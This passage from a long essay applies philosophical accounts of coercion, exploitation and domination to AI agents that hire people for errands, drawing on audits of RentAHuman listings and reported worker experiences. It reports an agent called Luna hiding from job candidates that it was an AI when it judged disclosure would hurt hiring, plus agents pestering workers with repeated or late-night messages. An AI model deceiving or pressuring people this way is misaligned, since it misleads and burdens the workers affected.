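Nozick would have called both acceptances voluntary, because he thought that other people's actions make a choice non-voluntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. De Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that on Olsaretti's account someone can be forced without anyone doing the forcing. This feature is arguably an advantage here, because her test applies whatever an AI agent turns out to be.

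Widerquist's condition in *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2008) is stricter. He argues that voluntary interaction requires an exit option, meaning a reasonable alternative to taking part in other people's projects. Suppose a second agent offers Owen $25 to water some plants. If that job is acceptable, lack of an alternative is no longer his reason for taking the envelope. Olsaretti could then call his choice voluntary, but Widerquist could not, because Owen must still work for somebody in order to eat. A busy marketplace can offer people acceptable jobs to choose between without giving them a reasonable way to avoid working for others.

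This doesn't mean that anyone should cancel Owen's deal. Bornschein points out that if courts refused to enforce agreements made out of need, the very poor would find it harder to trade and borrow. He also notes that an employee who may quit at any time has no enforceable duty to continue, while the employer must pay for work already done. A marketplace could treat Owen the same way, but if its escrow pays everything or nothing, he gets nothing for the work he has done if he stops halfway.

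The requester may still do wrong through the terms it sets. Bornschein discusses a traveller lost in the desert who meets someone who knows the way out. Olsaretti sees no injustice if the guide lets the traveller follow, but she sees one if the guide demands ten years of work at subsistence wages. She thinks a guide who sets such terms helps to force the traveller's choice. Bornschein doubts this, because being lost is what leaves the traveller without an alternative. But Olsaretti's distinction explains why the terms can matter even when the requester had no part in the worker's poverty.

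### Fair prices and deals that help both sides

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, and Wertheimer emphasised that the victim may gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker, lost in the desert, who buys a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker is far better off with the water, so any wrong must lie in the terms of the sale.

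Fair terms need not divide the gains equally, because an equal split rewards people who can afford to refuse. Suppose the delivery is worth $60 to the principal. Ruth's reservation wage, the lowest pay she will accept for the task, is $22, and Owen's is $8. At $25, the principal gains $35 from hiring either of them. Ruth gains $3, which is 8% of the combined gain, and Owen gains $17, or about a third. An equal split would pay Ruth $41 and Owen $34 for the same errand, even though Owen needs the money more.

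Wertheimer avoided this by defining a fair price as the price a competitive market would produce without undue pressure or unequal information. That price is the same for both workers, so the requester exploits neither of them if it is $25, however hungry Owen is, and underpays both if it is $40. John Locke similarly held that it is unjust to charge a ship's captain in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. A single public price prevents an agent from doing much the same by inferring from Owen's messages that he is desperate and offering him $10 while offering Ruth $25.

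Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder instead ask whether each party gains enough to meet their basic needs. This standard works reasonably well for a salary but poorly for one errand, because it's unclear whether $25 should cover Owen's needs for the afternoon or the week.

Another objection applies to any claim that a beneficial deal is wrong. The principal could have chosen not to send the envelope and would then have owed Owen nothing. Owen prefers $25 to that outcome and agrees to the job. If leaving him with nothing would have been permissible, it is hard to see how an offer that improves his position could be morally worse. Philosophers call this the nonworseness claim. Matt Zwolinski has pressed it in debates about price gouging, and *Exploitation as a Path to Development* (Barnes, 2013) discusses its use in defence of sweatshops. Even Zwolinski thinks some beneficial deals are wrongful,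 such as rescuing a stranded traveller in exchange for everything they own.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because being free to do nothing doesn't make one free to help in any way one likes. Someone may be entitled to stay out of a burning building, but if they go in and can carry out two children as easily as one, it would be wrong to leave one behind. Likewise, a principal who is free not to hire may still have to pay fairly if they do. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* notes that Wertheimer himself rejected the claim, and it defends a middle position, on which an exploitative job can be wrong even though outsiders shouldn't prevent it. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* is more lenient towards requesters. It argues that many standard cases of exploitation involve valid consent and may not be wrong. If so, the case against the $25 offer depends mostly on whether Owen's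 need undermines his consent.

### Power that the requester may never use

Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, define freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere at will in the other's choices, even if they never do. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) follows Pettit's later work, in which B dominates A exactly when B can interfere in A's choices and A has no control over how B does so. Penalties count as interference. If a person is choosing among X, Y and Z, and someone else attaches a penalty to Z, the person now has X, Y and a worse version of Z, and has lost the original choice even if they pick Z anyway.

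Before either worker accepts, the agent has little power of this kind over them, because it can withdraw the $25 offer but can't make their other options worse. Once they have crossed town, it can reject the video for any reason or none, and unless someone else can overrule it, it alone decides whether they are paid. Ruth can accept a wasted afternoon, but Owen has more to lose, so he has a stronger reason to put up with extra demands.

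Muldoon and Raekstad argue that bosses generally dominate workers because people without property have to work for somebody. They acknowledge that Pettit and Robert Taylor disagree, and that both think workers can have considerable control where markets are competitive or there is a basic income. They attribute Pettit's disagreement to a different view of the economy rather than a different concept of freedom. Whether a requester dominates Owen therefore depends partly on facts about his town, such as how many others are hiring there.

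| Test | Whether to do the task | How to do it | At what price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | No problem for either worker | A problem if the agent adds demands and threatens to keep earned pay, especially for Owen | A problem only if the agent cuts the price after the work |
| Voluntariness | A problem for Owen if he accepts because he must eat | A problem for Owen if he objects to filming people but can't afford to refuse | A problem for Owen if need is why he doesn't hold out for more |
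| Exploitation | No problem in itself, since both gain | A problem if the proof or the risk should earn extra pay | A problem for both if the fair market price is higher |
| Domination | Little problem for Ruth, more for Owen | A problem for both once they have started, if the requester can reject proof at will | A problem if the worker has no say in the price |

Ruth's decision to accept is free under every test. The tests give different results for Owen and suggest different ways to help him. Raising the price to $40 might end the exploitation, but it would make the offer even harder for him to refuse, and Muldoon and Raekstad insist that better pay doesn't remove domination. An income from elsewhere would make his acceptance voluntary and weaken the requester's power over him, but it wouldn't make $25 a fair price. With either change, he still wouldn't know whether the agent will accept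 his video.

### Foreseeing what a choice will bring

*Freedom under algorithms* (Donoghue, 2025) treats that uncertainty as a loss of freedom in its own right. Donoghue starts from a feminist theory of the "choosing subject", according to which people express who they are through their choices. They can do this only if they can follow how their choices lead to results. Donoghue imagines a diner who wants to eat healthily, but whose dishes bear no relation to what she orders. She has a full menu and nobody stops her from choosing, yet her choices don't serve her aims. He concludes that people choose freely only if they can reasonably foresee the consequences, and calls this requirement the foresight condition. He doesn't say how much foresight is enough, only that more is better.

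His technical argument concerns machine learning. Anyone who knows the rules of a tax program can work out what it will produce, but a system that learns its own patterns from data may baffle even its developers. The business scholar Kartik Hosanagar argues that making systems better at coping with new situations also makes them harder to predict. Donoghue's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that expert observers first took for a mistake. Explanations are of limited help because they usually come afterwards. A driver may learn why the software closed an account, but needed to know before making the choice, and the system may have changed since.

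The social argument is more original. People who work under a human manager can draw on shared customs, imagine themselves in the manager's place and notice warning signs. Donoghue interviewed an Amazon Flex courier whose first shift took him into central London. As it grew late, he returned about a dozen parcels to the depot rather than ring doorbells at an unsuitable hour, relying on a norm that most human managers would recognise. An apparently automated email told him that the company expected him to try every delivery. When he asked for some slack on a first attempt, the reply was that the company expected this whatever the circumstances.

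The evidence is less developed than the theory. Donoghue relies on interviews with British couriers and union representatives, and on reports of drivers losing their accounts for no reason they could identify. This evidence shows that workers experience decisions as random, but not how well they would have predicted a human manager's decisions.

The social argument also applies only partly to AI agents. Donoghue says that algorithms have no awareness of social context and can't take a worker's explanation into account. That is plausible for dispatch software, but an agent built on a language model can read "it was ten at night and the lights were off" and respond sensibly. Owen might even ask beforehand whether he will get paid if the office is shut. But he may not be able to rely on the answer, since the agent may judge differently later, or another program may check the video. A written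 rule that workers get paid for a reasonable attempt would help him foresee whether he will be paid better than a friendly conversation would.

Workers can foresee what an agent will do and still be subject to domination. An agent that always deducts $10 for arriving a minute late is predictable, which satisfies Donoghue's condition, but Muldoon and Raekstad would still object if workers had no control over the rule. Workers can also control a system they cannot predict. Members of a cooperative might vote to use dispatch software whose decisions none of them can foresee. They would control the system, at least collectively, but would still struggle to plan their week.

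### Whether software can coerce or dominate

According to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that only people, not mere circumstances, can coerce. A snowstorm may trap someone indoors, but it doesn't coerce them. An AI agent is harder to classify because it can make a demand, threaten a penalty for refusal and impose it without being a moral agent (something that can bear moral responsibility).

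Whether an AI agent can coerce someone into accepting a task depends on the theory of coercion. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* separates accounts that focus on how the victim's situation changes from accounts that focus on the coercer. On the first kind of account, a threat to keep Owen's $25 is the same threat whoever sends it. Mitchell Berman's account of wrongful coercion, by contrast, requires the coercer to propose something immoral, so an agent that can't act immorally can't wrongfully coerce anyone.

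Kiener points out that people use some claims about coercion to excuse the person who gave in and others to condemn the person who applied the pressure. So Owen may have a good excuse for giving in to an agent's threat even if the agent can't appropriately be blamed. Any blame would then fall on a person who set the agent up to make such threats or failed to prevent them.

Exploitation raises a similar problem, because philosophers disagree about whether people can exploit others by mistake. A principal who tells an agent to keep costs down may never see the $25 price. If exploitation requires awareness of an unfair advantage, delegating the pricing would give the principal an easy defence. But low pay is a predictable result of that instruction, so the defence is weak.

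Muldoon and Raekstad define algorithmic domination as subjection to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, in whole or in part. They say bosses hold that power because they choose to introduce the system and keep it running, and that this would remain true even if the software needed no human intervention. They also count as algorithmic domination a fictional case in which a legislator sets up machines to enforce a regime and then dies, but they don't take a position on whether only agents can dominate. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies* allows that people can be subject to an impersonal decision process as well as to another agent.

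Muldoon and Raekstad have in mind companies like Uber, where one firm designs the software and sets the terms. In an agent marketplace, that power is divided. The principal can overrule the agent, and so has the power to reject Owen's video even while asleep. This is less convincing if the principal has no idea that the agent can hire people. That doubt doesn't apply to the platform, which writes the rules for releasing money and settling disputes, and is still there when Owen takes his next job from a different requester. The platform is therefore the most likely to hold lasting power over him, while the principal has power mainly during the errand. Muldoon and Raekstad say that microwork, where people serve each requester for only a few minutes, needs a separate analysis, and agent-posted errands resemble microwork more than ride-hailing.

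### The case that agent-posted work makes people freer

In Resilience's *Gigification* (2025), London food courier Shaf Hussain says gig work offers "zero rights and zero protection". He also doubts he could ever work for someone again. He knows the companies control him but values the small degree of independence: "I've not got any human boss on me."

Agent marketplaces could offer more of what Hussain likes. Ruth knows the price before she accepts, whereas Uber fares change with demand. Donoghue reports that a British drivers' union has campaigned for fixed rates of £2.50 a mile plus 50p a minute so that drivers can plan their earnings, and a posted price offers similar certainty. Escrow also assures Ruth that the money exists, an assurance that many people doing odd jobs for cash don't have. She can decline without offending anyone or explaining herself.

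Donoghue's comparison with human managers even gives some support to this view. He counts it as an advantage that workers can tell when a manager is having a bad day and put off asking for a raise. That helps them predict the answer, but a republican would see the need to watch the boss's mood as a sign of domination. Workers don't need to please anybody if they only have to meet a written standard.

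How well protected a worker on an agent marketplace looks also depends on which human boss we compare the agent with. The worker looks badly protected next to the employees Donoghue describes, who have union representatives and access to employment tribunals. But the realistic alternative to a $25 errand is often casual work for a stranger, who may change the job halfway through or refuse to pay. A fixed price and money in escrow improve on that, provided the agent can't reject good work at will.

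Hickson (2023), in *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, acknowledges that defenders of gig work appeal to the freedom to choose when, where and how to work, but argues that this view of freedom hides serious threats to workers' liberty. The two workers show why both sides have a point. Ruth can use every freedom the marketplace offers, including ignoring it for a month, while Owen has the same formal freedoms but can't afford to use the most important one, turning work down, today. van Doorn (2024), in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, similarly connects a platform's power to the supports and dependencies in a worker's life. The number of requesters also matters. Where only a few are hiring, each has some power to set wages, and a worker who turns down $25 is less likely to get a better offer.

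## What published task listings show

Ruth and Owen are fictional, but agent marketplaces publish their listings, so anyone can look up some of the facts that a real worker's freedom depends on. A listing usually gives the price, the instructions, the proof the requester wants and the number of applicants. Researchers audited RentAHuman's listings in February and again in May 2026.

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded 303 listings from the site's public interface on 20 February, less than three weeks after the launch. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 records on 31 May and kept the 779 that advertised a task. Of the 981 records, 980 came from RentAHuman and one came from Human Pages. A third marketplace, GoHireHumans, had no jobs on offer that day. Neither sample is random. Launch week accounts for 57.1% of the February listings, and some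 of the searches behind the May collection failed. The company's business has also changed since then. Its Y Combinator description mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies, so the mix of tasks may now be different.

Both audits cover only advertisements. A listing doesn't show whether the chosen worker agreed to do the job, whether the two sides settled on other terms in private messages, whether any money left escrow, or what the job was like. A requester who demands a video may accept a text message, and a two-line listing may lead to many more demands in the chat. The audits are therefore good evidence of requesters' initial terms, but much weaker evidence of what workers end up doing.

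### Who appears to be hiring

In the February audit, 99 of the 303 listings (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, 47 through MCP and 52 through API keys. The site's requester-type field read "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 of these; two others read "other" and one read "founder". According to the guide that Pkg Stats reproduces, the agent fills in this field when it posts a listing, and Mehta and Deshkumar describe "human" as the default. The wrong labels mislead workers, but they may come from an unchanged default rather than an attempt to deceive.

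The channel and timing of a listing are better clues than the label. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", though a person's script could do that too. Seven listings from another requester are more revealing. Workers were asked to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address. At least one of the addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer being used, so a worwho followed the instructions would have sent the answer to their own machine. A careful reader would probably have noticed this, which suggests that no person checked that listing before it was posted. It does not suggest that an AI agent decided to make the calls.

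By May the labels had become more informative. YeckehZaare found 71 RentAHuman listings (about 9%) whose metadata identified the requester as an agent or bot, 676 labeled "human" and 31 labeled "other". In February, even after the launch-week rush, 24.3% of new listings had come through programmatic channels. If the share was still close to that in May, many listings from software were still labeled "human".

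A wrong label matters most when a worker has a question. Workers who think a person is hiring them may expect that person to understand why the library was shut or why the photograph came out dark. They may therefore accept a vague listing, and then find that a program is checking for a time stamp.

### What the task is for

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for listings that could help someone commit fraud or do other harm. They sorted these into six categories: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, social-media manipulation, getting round login checks, and abuse of referral schemes. Two coders labelled every listing independently and agreed well on which ones were relevant to security (kappa = 0.86, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

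The number of listings in these categories is less clear. The counts for the six categories add up to 35, or 12% of the sample, but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 cases of abuse, or 17%, when they test a set of screening rules. The categories are also broad. The coders put the delivery of a cold Pepsi to "my human David" under information gathering, along with the calls to the library, and either could be harmless. But they also left out listings they couldn't agree on, which lowers the count. The share is not negligible, but these figures don't show that one RentAHuman task in six is criminal.

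How much a worker could have known differs greatly between listings. One requester wanted somebody to take part in job interviews under another person's professional profile, and asked for "discretion". Anyone who accepts that task has been told enough to refuse it, and bears some responsibility for going ahead. The library caller formally makes the same decision about whether to do the task, but doesn't know what they are deciding, because confirming opening hours is an ordinary favour and gives them no such warning.

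A listing that paid people to create new accounts for somebody else, a clear warning sign, drew 87 applications. Some applicants may not have recognised the warning sign, and others may have recognised it but needed the money. The number of applications doesn't distinguish between these groups.

### What workers have to prove

On its home page, RentAHuman invites customers to "set the task, location, and proof you need". To provide that proof, a worker may have to reveal who they are, film a place, post from a personal account or report back for weeks, and the price does not indicate any of this. YeckehZaare calls such requirements the proof burden of a listing and divides them into thirteen kinds.

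| Requirement | What it covers | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Written confirmation or description | 57.8% |
| Physical-world action | Doing something in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photo | A photograph | 37.1% |
| Identity | A marker that identifies the individual worker | 30.9% |
| Link | A web link | 29.7% |
| Video | A recording | 26.6% |
| Account | Signing in to, verifying or posting from an outside account | 24.4% |
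| Screenshot | An image of a screen | 20.3% |
| Recurring monitoring | Work, availability or evidence on separate occasions | 19.4% |
| Public post | Something the worker publishes for others to see | 15.8% |
| Location | Evidence of where the worker was | 10.7% |
| Financial | A purchase, receipt or balance | 10.3% |
| Phone | A call or text message | 5.5% |

The figure for physical-world action seems to conflict with the February audit, in which Mehta and Deshkumar counted only 14 on-site listings. They put these at 8.3%, which is correct for the 168 listings then open but not for all 303. The market may have changed between February and May, but the two audits also measured different things. The February count relies on a field for whether a task allows remote work, whereas YeckehZaare's coders read the whole text. A requester might reasonably mark a job "remote" because it can be done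 in any town, even if someone has to go outside with a camera to do it.

YeckehZaare also combines the requirements into a score from 0 to 5. Coders start from the most demanding level that a listing matches:

| Score | What puts a listing at this level | Share with this final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No stated proof, or a bare written acknowledgement | 13.1% |
| 1 | A private written account of the work, or a link to one | 11.3% |
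| 2 | A screenshot, photo or other evidence of the finished work | 12.5% |
| 3 | Video, public-post, account, location or financial proof | 6.9% |
| 4 | Identity proof, recurring monitoring, or physical action together with certain other requirements | 8.5% |
| 5 | Extra points only | 47.8% |

The score then rises by one point for each of three conditions, up to a maximum of 5: the requester wants more than one type of evidence, the task combines physical action with proof or monitoring, or the worker has to post publicly or use an account.

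The envelope errand that Ruth and Owen accepted would score 4. It would start at 3 because they have to film the receptionist, then gain a point for combining physical action with proof. The shop photograph, with its location data, would start at 4, then gain one point for requiring two types of evidence and another for combining them with physical action. That makes 6, but scores are capped at 5.

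YeckehZaare calls scores of 4 and 5 "severe", and 438 of the 779 listings (56.2%) reach that level. The word describes a band on the scale, not measured harm. Many people would film a receptionist for $25 without hesitation. YeckehZaare chose the levels and points without asking workers, and a single request for proof of identity is enough to put a listing at 4. Someone who minds being filmed more than showing identification would want a different scale.

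The score also doesn't separate proof of the work from the work itself. If a requester wants pictures of a building, the requester is buying the photographs, yet they count the same as photographs that only confirm a delivery. The 56.2% is therefore better read as the share of listings that expose workers a good deal, by YeckehZaare's standards, than as the share with excessive checking.

The final coding looks fairly reliable. YeckehZaare discarded a first round in which coders had confused proof of location with physical action, and the second round changed 78% of the records. Two new coders then agreed in 90.2% of the 981 records on whether the listing scored at least 4. A third person settled their disagreements and reviewed most of the rest without seeing the earlier round's labels.

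For a worker, the particular requirements matter more than the total. The 438 high-scoring listings contain 154 different combinations of requirements, and the ten most common combinations account for only about a third of the listings. Someone might gladly photograph a street but refuse to post an advertisement from their own account, and they couldn't tell from a score of 5 which they were being asked to do. The requirements aren't always easy to spot, either. YeckehZaare wrote keyword rules to find them automatically, but the rules caught only 25 of the 241 listings in which human coders found a request for identity proof. The rules may have been crude, but a worker skimming a listing could also miss such a request.

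These requirements mainly affect how the worker does the task, since the proof required fixes much of the method in advance. They can also reduce the worker's control over whether to do it, because quitting doesn't reverse every step already taken. A courier who quits halfway through an errand has lost an hour, but a worker who has already sent identity documents can't take them back, whether or not they are paid.

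### Whether agents ask for more

YeckehZaare compared 72 listings whose metadata connected the requester with an agent or bot (the 71 on RentAHuman and the one from Human Pages) with the 676 labelled "human". The overall scores barely differed, with 58.3% of the agent-labelled listings and 55.9% of the human-labelled ones scoring 4 or 5. However, 75.0% of the agent-labelled listings (54 of 72) required at least one of physical-world action, location proof and recurring monitoring, compared with 55.3% of the human-labelled ones (374 of 676).

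YeckehZaare tested whether chance could explain the gap by grouping the listings by the requester's display name and recalculating the difference many times, each time randomly reversing the contributions of some groups. Fewer than 1% of the runs produced a difference at least as large as the observed one. That would normally be fairly strong evidence, but YeckehZaare seems right to be cautious and call the result a hypothesis.

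The main reason is that YeckehZaare picked the three features after looking at the data. There are 286 ways to choose three features out of thirteen, so choosing afterwards gives an analyst many chances to find a large gap. The choice also isn't obvious, because location proof on its own was rarer in the agent-labelled group (2.8% against 11.7%).

The 72 agent-labelled listings also come from only 20 display names, one of which accounts for half the listings. Recurring monitoring appeared in 38.9% of agent-labelled listings, compared with 17.3% of human-labelled ones. Without that one name, the agent-labelled share drops to 8.3%, about half the human-labelled share. The three-feature gap remained when that name was excluded, so it isn't due to one unusual requester.

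The mix of tasks explains more of the difference between the two groups. Research fieldwork made up 41.7% of the agent-labelled listings but only 7.8% of the human-labelled ones, and all 30 agent-labelled fieldwork listings had at least one of the three requirements. Of the other 42 agent-labelled listings, 24 (57%) did, which is close to the overall figure for human-labelled listings. When YeckehZaare compared listings within the same category, leaving out fieldwork, the odds of having at least one requirement were still 1.9 times as high for the agent-labelled group, but the uncertainty range of 0.8 to 4.3 included 1, which would mean no difference.

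Nobody has verified the labels. If many listings from software still carried the label "human" in May, the human-labelled group mixes listings from people and software. Random mislabelling would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, but mislabelling that depends on the kind of task or customer could create a false one.

Even if a new collection of listings, planned in advance, confirmed the gap, it wouldn't show that agents demand more proof than people do for the same work. An agent can do its own desk research and write its own copy, so it has more reason than a person to hire somebody for outdoor errands, and the gap could reflect that difference in jobs. Separating the two explanations would require comparing what agents and people ask for when they hire for the same job.

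### What a listing is worth to the worker

Excluding two joke listings at around a million dollars, the median price in the February sample was $25 per worker, and prices ranged from $1 to $1,000. 37.5% of the listings paid less than $10. Most listings (86.5%) offered a fixed sum and the rest offered an hourly rate, so the median mixes pay for whole jobs with pay by the hour.

Workers receive none of this unless a requester chooses them. One of the two auditors applied for a small social-media job, followed a public Instagram page as the listing asked, and sent in a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who also made no money in two days on the site.

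Mehta and Deshkumar infer a pattern they call "engage-then-ghost", in which the requester gets what it wants during the application stage and then never formally hires anyone. Escrow does not protect these applicants, because the duty to pay never begins. To support the inference, they cite the site's records, in which 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no filled places. They conclude that requesters exploit this gap in escrow widely and systematically.

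That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The test was a single application, and the requester had at most about three weeks to respond, because the paper came out 22 days after the site's launch. A requester can also mark a listing "completed" after finding somebody elsewhere or losing interest, and the site may not always have updated its count of filled places. The weakness is real, though. A version of the guide from May describes listings for which people upload photographs, videos or documents immediately instead of writing an application. It promises automatic payment only when a requester commissions a particular person, so a worker on an open listing may hand over finished work before anyone has agreed to buy it.

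Some of the February paper's totals also contradict each other. The text gives 50,953 applications, but a breakdown by channel gives 29,953. The lower number is probably right, since the channels add up to it and it fits the paper's conversion rates. The text also describes 295 of the 303 listings as filled or partly filled, but the paper's status counts show only 85 as assigned, completed or partly filled. The 295 is more likely the number of filled places, which is how the paper's next sentence treats it. Even then, 295 of 12,049 places is 2.4%, while the paper elsewhere reports that 0.8% of places were filled. The medians don't depend on these totals, but errors this large are a reason not to rely on any single figure.

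With that warning, the medians allow a rough estimate of hourly pay. The typical listing had 29 applications. Suppose the requester hires exactly one applicant, with each equally likely to be chosen, and pays in full. Suppose also that each application takes ten minutes and the task takes an hour. A worker then needs 29 applications, on average, to win one job. The applications take 290 minutes and the job takes 60, so the worker earns $25 for 350 minutes, or about $4.29 an hour.

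The time per application matters a great deal. At five minutes the figure rises to $7.32 an hour, and at two minutes to $12.71. Other assumptions could move it either way:

- Applicants are not equally likely to succeed. A good photographer who lives round the corner will do better than one in 29, and others will do worse.
- Some listings have hundreds of places, which improves the odds, although these tend to be the jobs that pay about a dollar.
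- Many applications led nowhere. If workers filled 295 places from 29,953 applications, about one application in a hundred succeeded, and the same sum gives roughly $1.40 an hour. That is too gloomy as a forecast, because more than half of the listings were still open.
- Competition may have eased after the launch. YeckehZaare found visible applications on only about half of the listings in May.

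Under any reasonable assumptions, a worker who does a $25 task that takes exactly an hour will typically earn less than $25 an hour, because the posted price doesn't cover the time spent looking for the task. With 28 rivals, the worker also has little chance of getting a higher price by holding out.

An hourly average also doesn't show how uneven the income would be. If Owen applied for ten such listings, each with the same odds, he would spend an hour and forty minutes on the applications and still have a 70% chance of winning none.

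## Accounts from people who took tasks from AI agents

People who have applied for listed tasks sometimes describe what happened next, which the listings don't show. Their accounts can show that something happened, and often how it happened, but not how common it is. Reporters look for odd stories, companies that stage stunts want coverage, and workers who were never paid have more reason to speak up than those who were. Detailed accounts are also rare compared with the thousands of completed jobs that RentAHuman's co-founder had counted by March.

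### Looking for work on RentAHuman

Reece Rogers, a reporter for the magazine WIRED, tried to get hired on RentAHuman within weeks of its launch. Wilkins retells the attempt in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, an article for the news site Futurism. Rogers asked for $20 an hour, below the site's default of $50, and heard nothing on his first afternoon. Cutting the rate to $5 made no difference. He then applied for a $10 job that involved listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no reply.

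His next application succeeded almost immediately. An agent offered $110 for delivering flowers to Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the delivery included marketing materials for an AI startup. Rogers didn't want to advertise a company he had never heard of, so he ignored the agent's next message. Within a day it had sent him ten messages, some only half an hour apart, and had also written to his work email address. A last job, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, fell through as well, and he earned nothing in two days.

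Rogers still controlled whether to do the task, since he stopped and lost only some time. But a human client would probably have given up after the third message, whereas an agent can easily keep sending reminders, which make refusing more unpleasant, though still possible. Rogers also had a salary and an article to write, so he could walk away more easily than someone who needed the $110. His experience suggests that a low rate doesn't help much when few requesters are looking, although he tried for only one afternoon.

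Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, did finish a job. In a second Futurism article, about why such hires keep looking like publicity stunts, Wilkins reports that an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired him in March 2026 to release a lobster into the sea and film it for $270. The agent's anonymous operators said it chose him from about 70 candidates after emailing quite a few of them. Alvarez rented a dinghy, released the lobster and posted pictures. A complaint on the agent's X account read, "We discussed video. These are photographs." He then posted underwater footage.

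Alvarez later wrote that he had spent two days on the job "only to be ignored and not get paid". According to the agent's account, the $270 had left escrow. Its operators said the payment had gone out but might have run into trouble, because RentAHuman "barely works for human users". Becher reported in the same month that the site's founders were fixing payment errors by hand, so the money could have left escrow without reaching Alvarez. Alvarez didn't respond to Wilkins's request for comment, and the dispute remains unresolved. Full payment would have come to $135 a day, or less if he paid for the boat himself.

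Good experiences are harder to find. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes one, in which Pierre Vannier was paid to check API keys (the codes that give a program access to a service) in software configuration files. Vannier runs an AI startup, so he is not a typical worker. The same article describes a $40 parcel errand in San Francisco that attracted 30 applicants but still hadn't been done two days later. It also reports that the site's most heavily promoted job, holding up a sign in public, was a contest that paid only three people, so everyone else who held up a sign worked for free.

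The lack of positive accounts is weak evidence that few workers are happy, because someone who collected a parcel, received $35 and thought no more about it would have no reason to contact a journalist.

### People who never get to choose

In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer describes signing up for RentAHuman to see the marketplace as a worker sees it. During registration, RentAHuman told him that bounties were not available in his country, without citing a law, so he had no tasks to accept, refuse or negotiate.

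He calls this a nationality filter, but the message he reports was about his country, so it may have excluded anybody who registered from Iran, whatever their passport. He also found on the payment page that money moves through ordinary cards and bank transfers. He infers that many people who most need foreign income couldn't collect it even if the site let them in, because their banks can't receive international payments. That is plausible, but he reasons from how banking works and doesn't count the people affected. His experience qualifies the claim on RentAHuman's home page that profiles list more than 100 countries, because the site evidently offers no bounties in at least one country.

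Other people end up working for an agent without signing up. Bhatt mentions an agent that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about their ingredients. The employees who answered could hang up, but they had seen no listing and received no pay for the task. Each call took perhaps a minute of an employee's shift, at the restaurant's expense, and together they saved the agent's user an evening on the phone.

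### The people behind the agents

People were closely involved in most of the reported RentAHuman cases. The flower delivery advertised a startup. According to Becher, Rogers found that human founders were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their companies. Wilkins also found a listing for someone to pick up supplements and then do the poster's laundry at a flat in San Francisco, and he took the poster to be a person looking for household help. These examples can't reliably show what proportion of tasks across the whole site are such cases, because reporters are much more likely to hear about a publicity stunt than a dull errand.

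The lobster job shows how a person and an agent can share decisions. The agent couldn't see photographs or video, so its operators watched the footage. They noticed that the moment of release was missing and told the agent, which then rebuked Alvarez. The operators said the agent's reactions were "all him" and that they had stepped in only a few times, to make sure the lobster would be properly looked after. They have an interest in saying so, because the joke depends on the agent seeming independent.

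Even if their description is accurate, people supplied the fact on which the agent judged Alvarez's work. They understood what the agent could and couldn't do, and they knew that a man was at sea with a lobster because of the agent. That was probably enough to meet the tracing condition, but it was of little use to Alvarez because they were anonymous. He received complaints from the agent's account, and the operators explained the missing money to a journalist.

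### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests how AI agents behave in real businesses. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each with an AI agent managing human staff. The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a budget of $100,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Andon Labs told it to make a profit. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, blooloop reports. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire.

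Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. The agent can therefore select workers and set their tasks but cannot withhold wages they have already earned. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes ordinary shop work, with attendants such as store lead Felix Johnson greeting customers and restocking shelves. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions early mistakes with staff schedules.

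Some applicants had less information than the eventual employees. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna didn't tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Those candidates could weigh the work and the pay, but they didn't know that their manager would be software.

The fullest account from an employee comes from Grzelczak, a barista at the Stockholm café. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that he first took the job advert, dated 1 April, for a joke, but got the job after a 30-minute interview with the agent, Mona. He says the salary is good, but that Mona messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for the café's purchases himself. Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations* reports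 the same complaints about contact outside working hours and time off, but both articles rely on Grzelczak's word.

Hanna Petersson, who works on Andon Labs' technical team, told reporters that Mona had chosen a good salary and that the company would have stepped in otherwise. It never had to, so nobody knows what the agent would have paid under more pressure. Petersson regards examining problems such as the night-time messages as part of the experiment, so Grzelczak had less human protection from them than from low pay.

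One of Andon Labs' founders said that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, which humans had to sign. Moneywise adds that the company's staff still approve significant purchases.

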